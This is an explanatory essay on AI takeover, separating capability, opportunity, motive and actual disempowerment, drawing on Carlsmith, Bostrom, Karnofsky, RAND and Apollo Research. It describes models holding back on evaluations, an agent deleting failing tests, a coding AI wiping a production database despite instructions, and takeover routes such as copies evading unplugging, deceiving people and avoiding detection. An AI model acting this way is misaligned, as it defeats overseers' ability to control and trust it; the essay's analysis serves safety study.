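# Whether AI could disempower humanity and whether it will: capability, opportunity, motive and outcome

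## Four different claims about AI and human power

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seek power that their developers did not mean them to have, and gain so much of it that humanity lastingly loses the ability to decide its own future. Four claims about this possibility are easy to confuse: that an AI system could take over, that it has the chance to, that it would want to, and that it does. The evidence for one can be strong while the evidence for the next is weak, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

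The example of a bookkeeper at a small firm shows how these claims differ. She knows the payment software well enough to send the firm's money to her own account and hide the transfer in the ledger. But a colleague carefully checks every payment before approving it, so for now she has no opportunity to steal. When the colleague goes on holiday and leaves her his password, she has the opportunity but doesn't take the money because she has no wish to steal. If she were deep in debt and did want the money, she might still never take it: she could lose her nerve, an aunt could pay off the debt, or the bank could stop the transfer.

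The claims need not become true in that order. A new clerk may want to steal long before he knows how. His firm could also lose all its money without any theft, if its largest customer went bankrupt. Similarly, humanity could lose its power through something other than a takeover.

The four claims are usually called capability, opportunity, motive and actual disempowerment. Capability is what a system would succeed in doing if it tried, in circumstances the speaker has to state. For example, the claim that the bookkeeper "could" rob the firm was true on the assumption that she worked alone. Opportunity is what the system's actual circumstances allow, and these include its access and permissions, the safeguards around it and the state of the world. Motive is whatever in its goals and incentives would lead it to try.

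| Claim | Question it answers | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: "it could take over" | Would the system succeed if it tried, in stated circumstances? | Tests of skill at the relevant tasks, with the system making a full effort |
| Opportunity: "it has the chance" | Do its actual access and the safeguards around it leave a way open? | Records of what the system can reach; attempts by testers to get past the safeguards |
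| Motive: "it would want to" | Would anything in its goals or incentives lead it to try? | Its behaviour where disobedience would pay; how its developers trained it; arguments about which goals make power useful |
| Actual disempowerment: "it does" | Has humanity lastingly lost the power to decide its own future? | Beforehand, only forecasts and indirect signs; afterwards, whether people can still reverse what has happened |

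The four claims in the table are harder to separate in practice, because evidence about one often rests on an assumption about another. A capability test, for example, assumes that the system is trying to do well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, since a system can fail a task because it lacks the skill or because something in its goals led it to hold back.

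### Agents, goals and power

An AI agent is a system that pursues an objective over many steps and chooses its own actions. Developers commonly build one by connecting a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) to tools such as a web browser or a command line. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes planning as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. His human example is a traveller who wants to go to New York, buys a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. This kind of planning is one of three properties of the systems he worries about, which he calls APS systems.

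The third claim requires a machine to have a motive only in the sense of a reason that follows from a goal plus some facts about the world. Saying that a machine has goals or motives in this sense does not imply that it has feelings. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against reading human drives into machines, as people do when they complain that the car did not want to start. He also points out that hardly anyone has a "drive" to fill out a tax return. People file their taxes because failing to do so causes trouble that gets in the way of other things they want.

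An AI system is misaligned when its goals lead it to behave in ways its developers did not intend. A coding agent that stops halfway because the disk is full has malfunctioned, but its goals did not cause the failure. If the agent is asked to make a program pass its tests and deletes the ones that fail, its goals are at fault. This definition depends only on what the developers intended, so an agent that helps its developer defraud pensioners, as the developer intended, is not misaligned.

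Misalignment doesn't have to involve power either. An agent that flatters its users against its developers' wishes is misaligned but may never seek more power. Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because a system that doesn't seek power can do a great deal of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power when people try to stop it. He compares this to a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

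Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever would help many different agents pursue many different aims in a given environment, such as money, computing hardware or political influence. Disempowerment means that humanity as a whole permanently loses the power to decide the future. A war or blackout that killed millions would not qualify if the survivors could still rebuild and govern themselves. But if people no longer had any say in the world's course, that would count as disempowerment even if they lived comfortably. Carlsmith uses a separate premise to address whether disempowerment would also be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He adds that he does not assume it is always good for humans to keep power.

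### Conditional probability

Forecasts about AI takeover often come as conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance that one thing is true given that another is. Writers put a vertical bar between the two, and the definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Invented numbers make it concrete. Take 1,000 bookkeepers. Of these, 200 know how to steal from their firm unnoticed. Of those 200, 50 can make payments without a second approval. Of those 50, 5 want to steal, and of those 5, 1 does. Writing C for capability, O for opportunity, M for motive and D for the deed, and assuming that nobody steals without the other three in place, the chance that a bookkeeper picked at random steals is

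P(D) = P(C) × P(O | C) × P(M | C, O) × P(D | C, O, M) = 200/1,000 × 50/200 × 5/50 × 1/5 = 1/1,000.

One in five is the probability that a bookkeeper steals if she has the skill, the chance and the wish. A newspaper that printed it as the rate of theft among all bookkeepers would overstate the rate by a factor of 200. It also matters which condition is taken as given. Every thief in the example had the capability, so the probability of capability given theft is 1, but the probability of theft given capability is 1 in 200.

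Less obviously, each factor has to be measured within the group that meets the earlier conditions. Suppose that a fifth of the 1,000 bookkeepers would like to steal, but only a tenth of the 50 who can pay out money alone, perhaps because firms give that authority to people they have reason to trust. Multiplying by a fifth instead of a tenth would give 2 in 1,000, twice the true rate. With AI, the dependence might run either way. Developers may give wide access only to systems that have behaved well, or competition may push them to give it to whatever system is most capable. Carlsmith therefore states each of his premises after the first as conditional on the ones before it.

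### Means, motive and opportunity

Lawyers separated these claims long before anyone applied them to machines. In *Institutio Oratoria* (Butler's translation, 1920), the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian told advocates in cases of disputed fact to ask whether the accused meant to commit the act, whether he was in a position to do it, and whether he did it. The second question covered place and time, such as whether a theft happened somewhere secluded or busy and by day or night, as well as means, such as armed followers. Modern usage treats opportunity and means as separate questions.

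He was clear that having a motive does not prove that someone committed the crime. He advised the defence, if it had nothing better, to say that everyone is liable to fear, hatred and hope, and that many people act on these without committing any crime. He also thought that the same motive weighs differently with different people: poverty may explain a theft, but not if the accused is a man like Fabricius, whom Romans remembered as incorruptible. He treated opportunity as indispensable, since an accusation fails if the accuser cannot show that the accused was able to act. He noticed that the same evidence can count under more than one heading, because the circumstances that made a crime easy also help to show whether the accused hoped to get away with it.

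Later law kept the headings apart. Wills's nineteenth-century *An Essay on the Principles of Circumstantial Evidence* covers motives to crime in one section and preparations and opportunity in another. Rule 404(b) of the American federal rules of evidence, as printed in the U.S. Code (2015), bars lawyers from using a person's other crimes to argue that he has a bad character and therefore acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. A court may still admit the same crimes as proof of motive or opportunity, which the rule lists separately.

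In a criminal trial, though, means, motive and opportunity help to settle who was responsible for something that has already happened, such as a death or a theft. An AI takeover has not happened, and the question is whether it will.

Military analysts approach a forward-looking question of that kind with the formula that threat equals capability times intent. In *The origin of threat assessment*, Greenhough traces it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Greenhough calls it a quasi-formula, and neither quantity has units. But multiplying them does mean that the threat is zero if either factor is zero, so neither a heavily armed ally nor a bitter enemy with no weapons is a threat.

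Two features of Singer's wording matter for AI. He wrote about perceived threat and estimated factors, but the later saying drops "perceived" and "estimated", even though an estimate of zero intent can be wrong. He also had no separate term for opportunity. An analyst comparing two armies can perhaps treat a state's circumstances as part of its capability. This is harder to justify for an AI system, because its opportunities can change greatly while its skills stay the same. The same model can run in a sealed test environment one day and with access to a company's whole network the next.

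### Why intelligence does not settle motive

Both of these older schemes assume that ability and purpose vary independently. Some people doubt this about very intelligent machines, because they think a mind clever enough to take over the world would also be wise enough not to. The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012 and repeated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It holds that, with minor exceptions, how intelligent an agent is puts no limit in principle on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other.

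The argument depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book, agrees and concludes that intelligence in this sense does not guarantee benevolence. Bostrom allows minor exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that could rewrite itself and badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

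The main objection comes from moral philosophy. If there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, then it seems a sufficiently intelligent agent would end up good. Bostrom answers that such an agent could reason flawlessly about how to achieve its goals and still lack whatever ability it takes to grasp moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but it need not make the man any worse at planning, and planning is what lets an agent affect the world.

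The reply succeeds partly by definition, since it sets aside any richer kind of understanding that might bring good values with it. A critic can grant that intelligence can exist without good values in principle and still hold that the two tend to develop together in the minds people will actually build. Human examples do little to settle this. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* cites some which hint that high intelligence does not strongly affect people's ethics, but on Bostrom's account all human minds form one small cluster among the possible ones, so a pattern among humans is weak evidence about other kinds of minds.

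The thesis is a claim about what is logically possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. It also does not give the probability that a particular system will have dangerous or safe goals. It does rule out inferring a system's goals, whether dangerous or safe, from its capability alone. A different thesis does connect capability with motive. It holds that power is useful for so many goals that agents with quite different goals have some reason to seek it, and it needs a separate argument.

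### A different remedy for each claim

The firm with the bookkeeper can split up the work so that no employee learns the whole payment system, which reduces capability. It can insist on a second approval and change the passwords, which removes opportunity. Careful hiring and decent pay make a motive less likely. Insurance and regular audits can keep a theft from ruining the firm, though they don't prevent an attempt.

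The measures available for AI divide in the same way. A developer worried about capability can delay training a system with certain skills or decline to train it at all. One worried about opportunity can restrict the system's access and monitor how it uses the access it has. Work on motive means changing the system's goals through training and finding ways to check that the change worked. To guard against the outcome itself, governments and companies can prepare to detect an attempt early and undo its effects while people still can.

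A mistake about which claim is in doubt can therefore misdirect effort. Restricting a system's access is wasted effort if the system could not do the harm in any circumstances, and a test showing that a system is capable does not show whether its goals need fixing. The remedies also differ in how long they last. Singer's paper, part of a discussion of disarmament, ended with a proposal to place weapons in the custody of the United Nations, which is a remedy for capability. Greenhough observes that the Soviet threat in fact ended with the fall of the Soviet Union, which removed the intent. Such a threat can return without any new weapons if a later government has different aims. Likewise, an AI developer who relies on good goals alone, without limiting capability or opportunity, has to be right about those goals for as long as the system runs.

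## Capability: what it means to be able to disempower humanity

Philosophers have argued since the early twentieth century about what it means to be able to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific abilities, using the example of a trained tennis player. Her training gave her the general ability to serve, which she has even when she is miles from any court and has no racquet. She also has the specific ability when she stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, because nothing then prevents her from serving.

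Capability is a general ability, which a system can have without the opportunity to use it. An AI system in a sealed test environment may have the skill to break into a power company's network but no connection to any network, just as a tennis player may know how to serve but have no racquet. A general ability can also be narrow, like that of a player who can serve only on windless days. Likewise, "it could take over" might mean that a system would succeed against alert governments, or only that it would succeed if everyone left it alone for ten years with unlimited computing power.

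### Success if the system tried

The best-known theory of ability is the conditional analysis, which holds that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. It suits the question of AI takeover because it defines capability by what would happen if an AI tried, however unlikely it is to try, and so separates capability from motive. But it handles bad luck poorly. When a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, the analysis implies that she was unable to make it, though most people would say that she was able to. On Jaster's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to.

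Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to AI. They hold that a model can do a task if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. In their sense, a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at that task, so trying doesn't require a will.

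Harding and Sharadin propose a test for whether a model is trying to do a task. If it is, a change that matters to the task should change its output, and a change that doesn't matter should not. Suppose someone tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer, but it would also answer 57 if the first number were 24, so it wasn't trying to add. Harding and Sharadin would discard this answer and judge the model's ability to add only on the cases where it tried.

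The phrase "some set of background conditions" is too broad for claims about takeover, because the conditions could include a world with no defences, where a fairly modest system might count as capable. Harding and Sharadin also describe a narrower kind of claim, about what a model can do where people will actually use it, with some conditions held fixed. A claim about takeover must also hold some conditions fixed, so the speaker has to state the circumstances. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the system must also succeed reliably in those circumstances.

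Nobody can run that test. Harding and Sharadin list several kinds of capability that seem unsuited to any standard test, including those that would be dangerous to train into a model. Evaluators have to infer the whole capability from parts such as hacking or persuasion, and the inference is reliable only to the extent that the parts resemble the whole. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who claims he can spot forged Ming vases. If the examiners test him only on vases from another dynasty, they can judge his skill with Ming vases only so far as the two kinds are alike.

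### A system that never tries

On the conditional definition, a system that has handled ten million requests without attempting to gain power may still be capable of taking over, since its record shows what it did and not what it would have achieved if it had tried. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt or an intervention inside the model can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through more training. A latent ability to take over would count as a current capability, but an absent one would not, even if a month of training could supply it.

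It is harder to say whether a system is able to disempower humanity if it cannot try. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls that he cannot bring himself to touch, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The conditional analysis implies that he is able to take one, because he would succeed if he chose to. Lehrer thought this was plainly wrong. Developers might similarly train a system so thoroughly against seeking power that no ordinary input would lead it to try.

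Lehrer seems to be right about everyday speech, but the conditional verdict is more useful for judging AI risk, because the aversion is a fact about motive and can change separately from the skill. Someone who stole a copy of the system could train away the aversion and keep the skill. On this usage, however, "capable" also covers systems that pose little danger as they stand. Capability in this sense can also be hard to test. Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims about a model's ability in areas where it tries on only a very narrow range of requests, and suggest that evaluators may then have to look at its internal workings. A system that never tries is the extreme case, since it may well be capable but its behaviour gives almost no evidence either way.

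### Success once in a hundred attempts

Philosophers distinguish a simple ability from an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, but not the intentional ability. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point with an imaginary program that picks every word fragment at random. By luck it could print a flawless plan for world conquest, but nobody would credit it with strategic skill.

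A system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts falls between luck and skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on a model's probability of solving a task. Success is practically impossible below the lower threshold, and the model has a stable capability above the higher one, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses. One success in a hundred would fall short of most standards of reliability. But Harding and Sharadin note that the right threshold depends on the task, and that for something harmful, such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern. This applies even more to takeover, since a lasting loss of power has to happen only once.

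How much a 1% chance matters depends on how many attempts the system gets. If the attempts are independent and failure costs nothing, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which passes one half at the 69th attempt. Failure in a takeover attempt would probably not be free, because people might notice and shut the system down. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* the chance that a failed attempt is the last one. If the system otherwise keeps trying, its chance of eventual success is

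p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

If each attempt by an AI to disempower humanity has a 1% chance of success, its chance of eventually succeeding is 1% if every failure prevents further attempts, about 9% if one failure in ten does, and 100% if none does and it can keep trying indefinitely. The same success rate can therefore be a minor danger in one setting and a grave one in another. Stating the success rate and what happens after a failure is more informative than saying only whether the AI is capable.

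### Copies that succeed only together

Suppose a thousand copies of one model could disempower humanity by working together, but each would fail every time on its own. The group has the capability and no single copy does, so a claim about capability has to specify which it is about. Harding and Sharadin argue that people draw the boundaries of a model largely by convention. They suggest that when developers chain many calls to a model together in complex ways, the whole arrangement should be treated as a new model. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith similarly allows one AI system to consist of many smaller systems interacting.

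It is less obvious what it means for a group to try. If one copy attempts a takeover while the other 999 carry on with their usual work, the attempt fails, but this doesn't show that the group lacks the capability. The group has the capability if it would succeed when enough copies try together. That condition assumes a lot. Skill at coordinating is part of the group's capability, but the copies also need some way to communicate, which is a matter of opportunity, and some common aim, which is a matter of motive. Testing a single copy can understate what a developer has built, because running more copies can create a new capability even though no copy has become more skilled.

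### Carlsmith's APS systems

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.

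Agentic planning means using a model of the world to choose one's own actions, as a traveller does when working out how to get to New York. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, does this too, and so do various self-driving cars, as far as Carlsmith understands them. Thermostats and forest fires don't, although both have fairly predictable results. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify a language model either, because the model isn't using the plan to choose its own actions.

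A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, it could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as a human could. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too, since they seem to combine a rather limited map for planning routes with short-term predictions of what will happen on the road, though he says he has not investigated this.

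Only the first of these properties is mainly about how much a system could achieve. Carlsmith includes the other two, planning and strategic awareness, because arguments about the usefulness of power apply only to a system that can recognise that power would help it and act accordingly. These two properties are therefore partly about motive. He also says that an agentic planner need not have any particular opportunities to act, so a system that can only answer questions may count as one.

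An APS system is therefore not necessarily able to take over. Carlsmith says that he errs on the side of conditions that are necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and that his definition includes some weaker systems that might not be very threatening on their own or even in aggregate. The definition requires superiority on only some set of powerful tasks, so a system that is the world's best hacker but a poor judge of people could qualify. Such a system might do enormous damage to computer networks but be unable to govern a country or keep one from recovering.

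Carlsmith would favour a stricter standard, under which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he doesn't think AI would have to meet it to be dangerous. He has not yet heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and doubts that one exists. His doubt is reasonable, because many combinations of skill, numbers and circumstance might be enough. If there is no such threshold, the arrival of APS systems would not by itself show that takeover had become possible.

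### Enough power to defeat everyone else

Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" is a much stricter standard. It means a lead over everyone else large enough to allow complete world domination. If two rival AI systems could each overpower humanity but each would block the other, neither has a decisive strategic advantage. The advantage also depends on resources, so it combines capability with some of the system's circumstances. A government that controlled a powerful AI could have such an advantage too. Its conquest of the world would not be an AI takeover if the AI did what its developers intended.

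Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems could overpower humanity without any one of them having such a lead. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He sets aside whether AIs would want to do this and asks what would happen if, for some strange reason, people kept building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity.

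Part of his answer follows Bostrom, who imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers" such as improving its own design, breaking into computers across the world and inventing overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on them. He assumes an AI that can do roughly what a human can do working remotely from a computer, and asks how many copies its makers could run. Training a model usually takes far more computation than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for running one copy:

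10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computing power that produced the first such system could thus run some 300 million copies for a year each. By Karnofsky's estimate, that is 5 to 10 percent of a world working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

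Karnofsky expects that a large population of AIs would find a way around people unplugging their servers, though he agrees that unplugging them would make things harder for the AIs. They might get people to rent servers for them through persuasion, payment or threats, or make a company's computers appear to be doing ordinary work. He also argues that a balance of power among AIs belonging to many companies and governments wouldn't help if the AIs coordinated against humans.

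That answer follows from Karnofsky's supposition, but it won't move someone who doubts that the AIs would coordinate. His answer about unplugging depends on circumstances, including weak computer security and people willing to help. The essay makes a fairly strong case that human-level skill could be enough if there are very many AIs with a common purpose and security is poor. Its case is weaker without those conditions, although Karnofsky argues that even one AI could copy itself onto hacked servers and grow from there. He thinks that anyone who accepts that AI could disempower humanity should already be worried, before hearing why an AI might attack. One can agree with him and still have no view on how likely an attack is.

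### What RAND found an AI would need

In 2025, a team at RAND, an American research organisation, asked a similar question about extinction: whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

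Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, Vermeer writes, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. But a combination of pathogens could perhaps kill nearly everyone it reached, and the AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The RAND team could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction and did not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Heating the planet until nowhere was habitable looked physically feasible, because it would take only a few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year. However, the team found it unclear what part an AI would play in producing them.

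Across the scenarios they identified four things that an AI would need. Vermeer calls all of them capabilities, but they are of different kinds.

| What an AI would need | Kind of condition | What complicates the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Aim | A person could supply the objective, as well as the AI's training |
| Control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants | Access | A skilled hacker can gain access that nobody granted |
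| Persuading or deceiving people, and avoiding detection | Ability | The skill required depends on how closely people are watching |
| Surviving and operating without human maintainers | Ability and access | It depends on whether robots and automated power supplies exist |

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four requirements would fail. If so, denying an AI any one of them, whether or not it is a skill, is enough to prevent extinction by these routes.

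Extinction is also a different test from disempowerment, which could happen with billions of people still alive. A finding that some people would survive therefore doesn't show that humanity would stay in charge. In reply to the study, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI that had taken control could get rid of the survivors over any length of time. This is a fair criticism of treating extinction as a single campaign, but it assumes that an AI could gain control and keep it. A claim about the capability to disempower humanity has to establish that assumption.

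### Why the bar moves

The second *International AI Safety Report* judged that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. How much better AI would have to get depends on the world as well as on the AI. Brilliant hacking, for example, would have gained an AI very little in 1950. Carlsmith notes that the power that comes with skill at a given task can shift dramatically as society and technology change.

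Better defences increase the capability an AI would need to disempower humanity. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) estimates how much several measures could reduce the spread of airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately telling infected people to quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system of the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, so a disease that each sufferer would otherwise pass to 15 others would reach fewer than one on average and die out. The factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. Even so, an AI skilled enough to design a pandemic today might fail with the same skill in a world with these precautions.

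Automation reduces the skill an AI would need to disempower humanity. In a paper on robotics, RAND warned policymakers that millions of robots might one day be only a software update away from serving as bodies for hostile AI. Today, an AI that killed or drove off the people who maintain its power supply would soon stop running. If robots did that maintenance, the same AI could carry on without those people, even though it was no more skilled than before.

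## Opportunity: what a system's circumstances allow

The philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that "he can" may mean that he has the ability to do something, that he has the opportunity, or that he has both and could do it here and now. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) takes Austin as its starting point. A tennis player who is miles from any court has the ability to play but not the opportunity. A British citizen has the opportunity to apply for a British passport even if she lacks the ability to fill in the form correctly.

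An AI system lacks the opportunity to do something when its actual circumstances would make it fail even if it had the skill and tried.

### Ability and ableness

The political theorist Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), uses the word "ableness" for ability together with the chance to use it. *Power to and power over* (2012), an article on theories of power, explains that someone's abilities cover everything she could bring about if certain conditions held, while her ableness covers only what she can bring about under actual conditions. An AI model on a sealed computer therefore has the same abilities as a copy that manages a bank's network, but far less ableness.

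How a system's circumstances came about doesn't affect what they allow. *What is Power?* (2023), a set of reading notes from Fair Start Movement, quotes Morriss's example of a man in a locked room, who cannot get out whether someone locked him in on purpose or the wind blew the door shut. An AI system may lack a way to do harm only because nobody has yet built the robots it would need. It may also have a way that nobody meant to give it, because an engineer forgot to close an old account.

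A list of the resources a system has access to is a natural measure of its opportunity, but it can mislead. Morriss calls it a fallacy to reduce power to resources. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that there is no fallacy if one measures resources relative to other people's, since what someone can do with money depends on how much everyone else has. On either view, counting an AI system's servers would not be enough. A thousand servers might overwhelm a small company's defences but have no effect on a firm that runs a million.

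### Options and incentives

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to control a system through its circumstances. Controlling its options means limiting what it could do even if it tried, for example by running it on a computer without internet access. Controlling its incentives means controlling which of its available actions make sense given its objectives. A system that could impersonate a human might refrain because it knows that people would catch it and that getting caught would set back its goals. It might also get more of what it wants by cooperating.

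Carlsmith illustrates both with a contractor called Bob. Carlsmith and Bob each want money for themselves, but this need not be a problem when Carlsmith hires Bob. He pays Bob for his work and doesn't give him access to the company bank account, which removes the option of stealing from it. Social and legal pressures also give Bob less incentive to steal, even if he could.

The law and the missing password are both part of Bob's circumstances, but the missing password belongs to opportunity and his fear of being caught belongs to motive. This is because the missing password would make him fail if he tried to take the money, however much he wanted it. If he had the password and was only afraid of prison, he would get the money if he tried, and would go to prison later, if at all.

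The missing password stops Bob whether or not he knows he lacks it, but the threat of prison stops him only if he expects to be caught and minds going to prison. A dummy camera may therefore deter him, while a working camera he doesn't know about won't.

Some measures affect both opportunity and motive. If an accountant checks every payment and can cancel it before the money leaves, she removes the opportunity, and knowing that she checks may also discourage Bob from trying. If she checks the books a month later, after Bob has spent the money, she can only deter him. Similarly, people who monitor an AI system remove an opportunity if they can stop an action in time, but if they only read the records afterwards, they affect at most the system's incentives.

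Deterrence has a specific weakness against takeover. A thief who gets away with the money still lives in a country with police, but an AI system that took over would have removed the people who could punish it. A penalty can therefore deter an attempt only to the extent that the attempt might fail. The chance of failure depends partly on whether people have closed off the system's options.

Carlsmith warns that Bob's skill can undo both kinds of control. If Bob were better at hacking, he might get into the bank account without Carlsmith knowing. If he were better at avoiding detection, he would have less reason to fear the law. Carlsmith concludes that security, monitoring and enforcement have to improve as AI systems become more capable, and suggests that other AI systems might help. Opportunity therefore depends partly on capability, since a capable enough system may create its own opportunities.

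### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, build a framework on a system's circumstances for policymakers who want to reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems now. Stix and colleagues agree that a framework based on capabilities and propensities (how systems tend to behave in real use) would be ideal, but they think policymakers could not yet act on one, because researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI would need, what smaller skills make them up, and how much of each would be dangerous.

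Researchers disagree about whether an AI would have to be able to copy itself to survive and spread on its own. Companies also measured similar skills in different ways when the *Playbook* appeared. One of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research was fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's corresponding threshold was that a system had substantially accelerated AI progress. Stix and colleagues add that thresholds for single skills usually don't cover the danger of several skills in combination.

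Stix and colleagues propose acting on three other factors. One is the deployment context, meaning a system's task and where it does it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the army aim its weapons. They class critical infrastructure, some military uses and AI research as high-stakes contexts and advise particular care there. A malfunction in these settings could do severe harm, and one failure may set off others before anyone has time to respond.

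Affordances are the resources and openings that an environment gives a system for affecting the world, such as an email account or the means to run code. Permissions determine which of its skills the system is authorised to use through those affordances. To post on a social media site, for example, a system needs both a way to reach the site and permission to publish there. With access alone, it might only be able to read posts. Stix and colleagues advise asking whether the task needs each affordance, considering what else the system could do with it, and granting only the permissions that the task requires.

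A permission limits opportunity only if something enforces it. Stix and colleagues cite a coding AI that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make any changes. The system was still able to make changes, so the instruction protected the database only if the system followed it. If the database software had blocked the command, the system would have lacked the opportunity unless it could get around the block.

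The framework still has to take capability into account, because how tightly to restrict a system depends on what it could do with the access it has. A system with an email account is much more dangerous if it is a brilliant manipulator than if it is a clumsy writer. Stix and colleagues call their approach complementary to work on capabilities, and they expect it to become harder to maintain. Restrictions make a system less useful, so companies and governments will have growing reasons to relax them. More advanced systems might also persuade people to grant more access, or find ways around the restrictions.

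### Degrees of losing control

Stix and colleagues also found that people use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it partly as losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, which could cover a system that cheats on a test today. Other definitions require that there be no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what writers usually mean, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions. Twelve of these were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

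| Degree | Harm and chance of recovery | Example | Share of the 12 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain | An AI agent buys something without asking its user | None |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and people slowly recover them | 8 |
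| Strict loss of control | The most severe harm possible, with no recovery | Human extinction | 4 |

Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US assessment of national risks. They rank scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). But they use the same cost estimate for both, so their graph cannot show a disaster that is severe but brief. They acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect measure.

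These degrees do not correspond exactly to disempowerment. Bounded loss of control can be terrible, but people eventually contain it, so humanity does not permanently lose the power to decide its future. Strict loss of control includes extinction, which would end that power. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because of its "uncertain nature", but their upper boundary is the point at which humanity loses all control over its future. That seems to include a world where people survive but have no say in what happens.

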